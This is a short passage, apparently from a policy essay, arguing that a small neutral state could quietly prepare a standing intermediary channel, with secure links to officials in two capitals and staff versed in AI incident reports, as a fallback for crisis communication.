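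An intermediary meant as a fallback has to be ready before anyone needs it. It would need secure links to named officials in both capitals, people who understand AI incident reports, and perhaps a drill once or twice a year. Neither government has a strong reason to pay for this while their presidents are on good terms, and asking for it might seem to cast doubt on the friendship. A small state could quietly build most of it at its own expense, as Norway did with its contacts, and might never need to use it.
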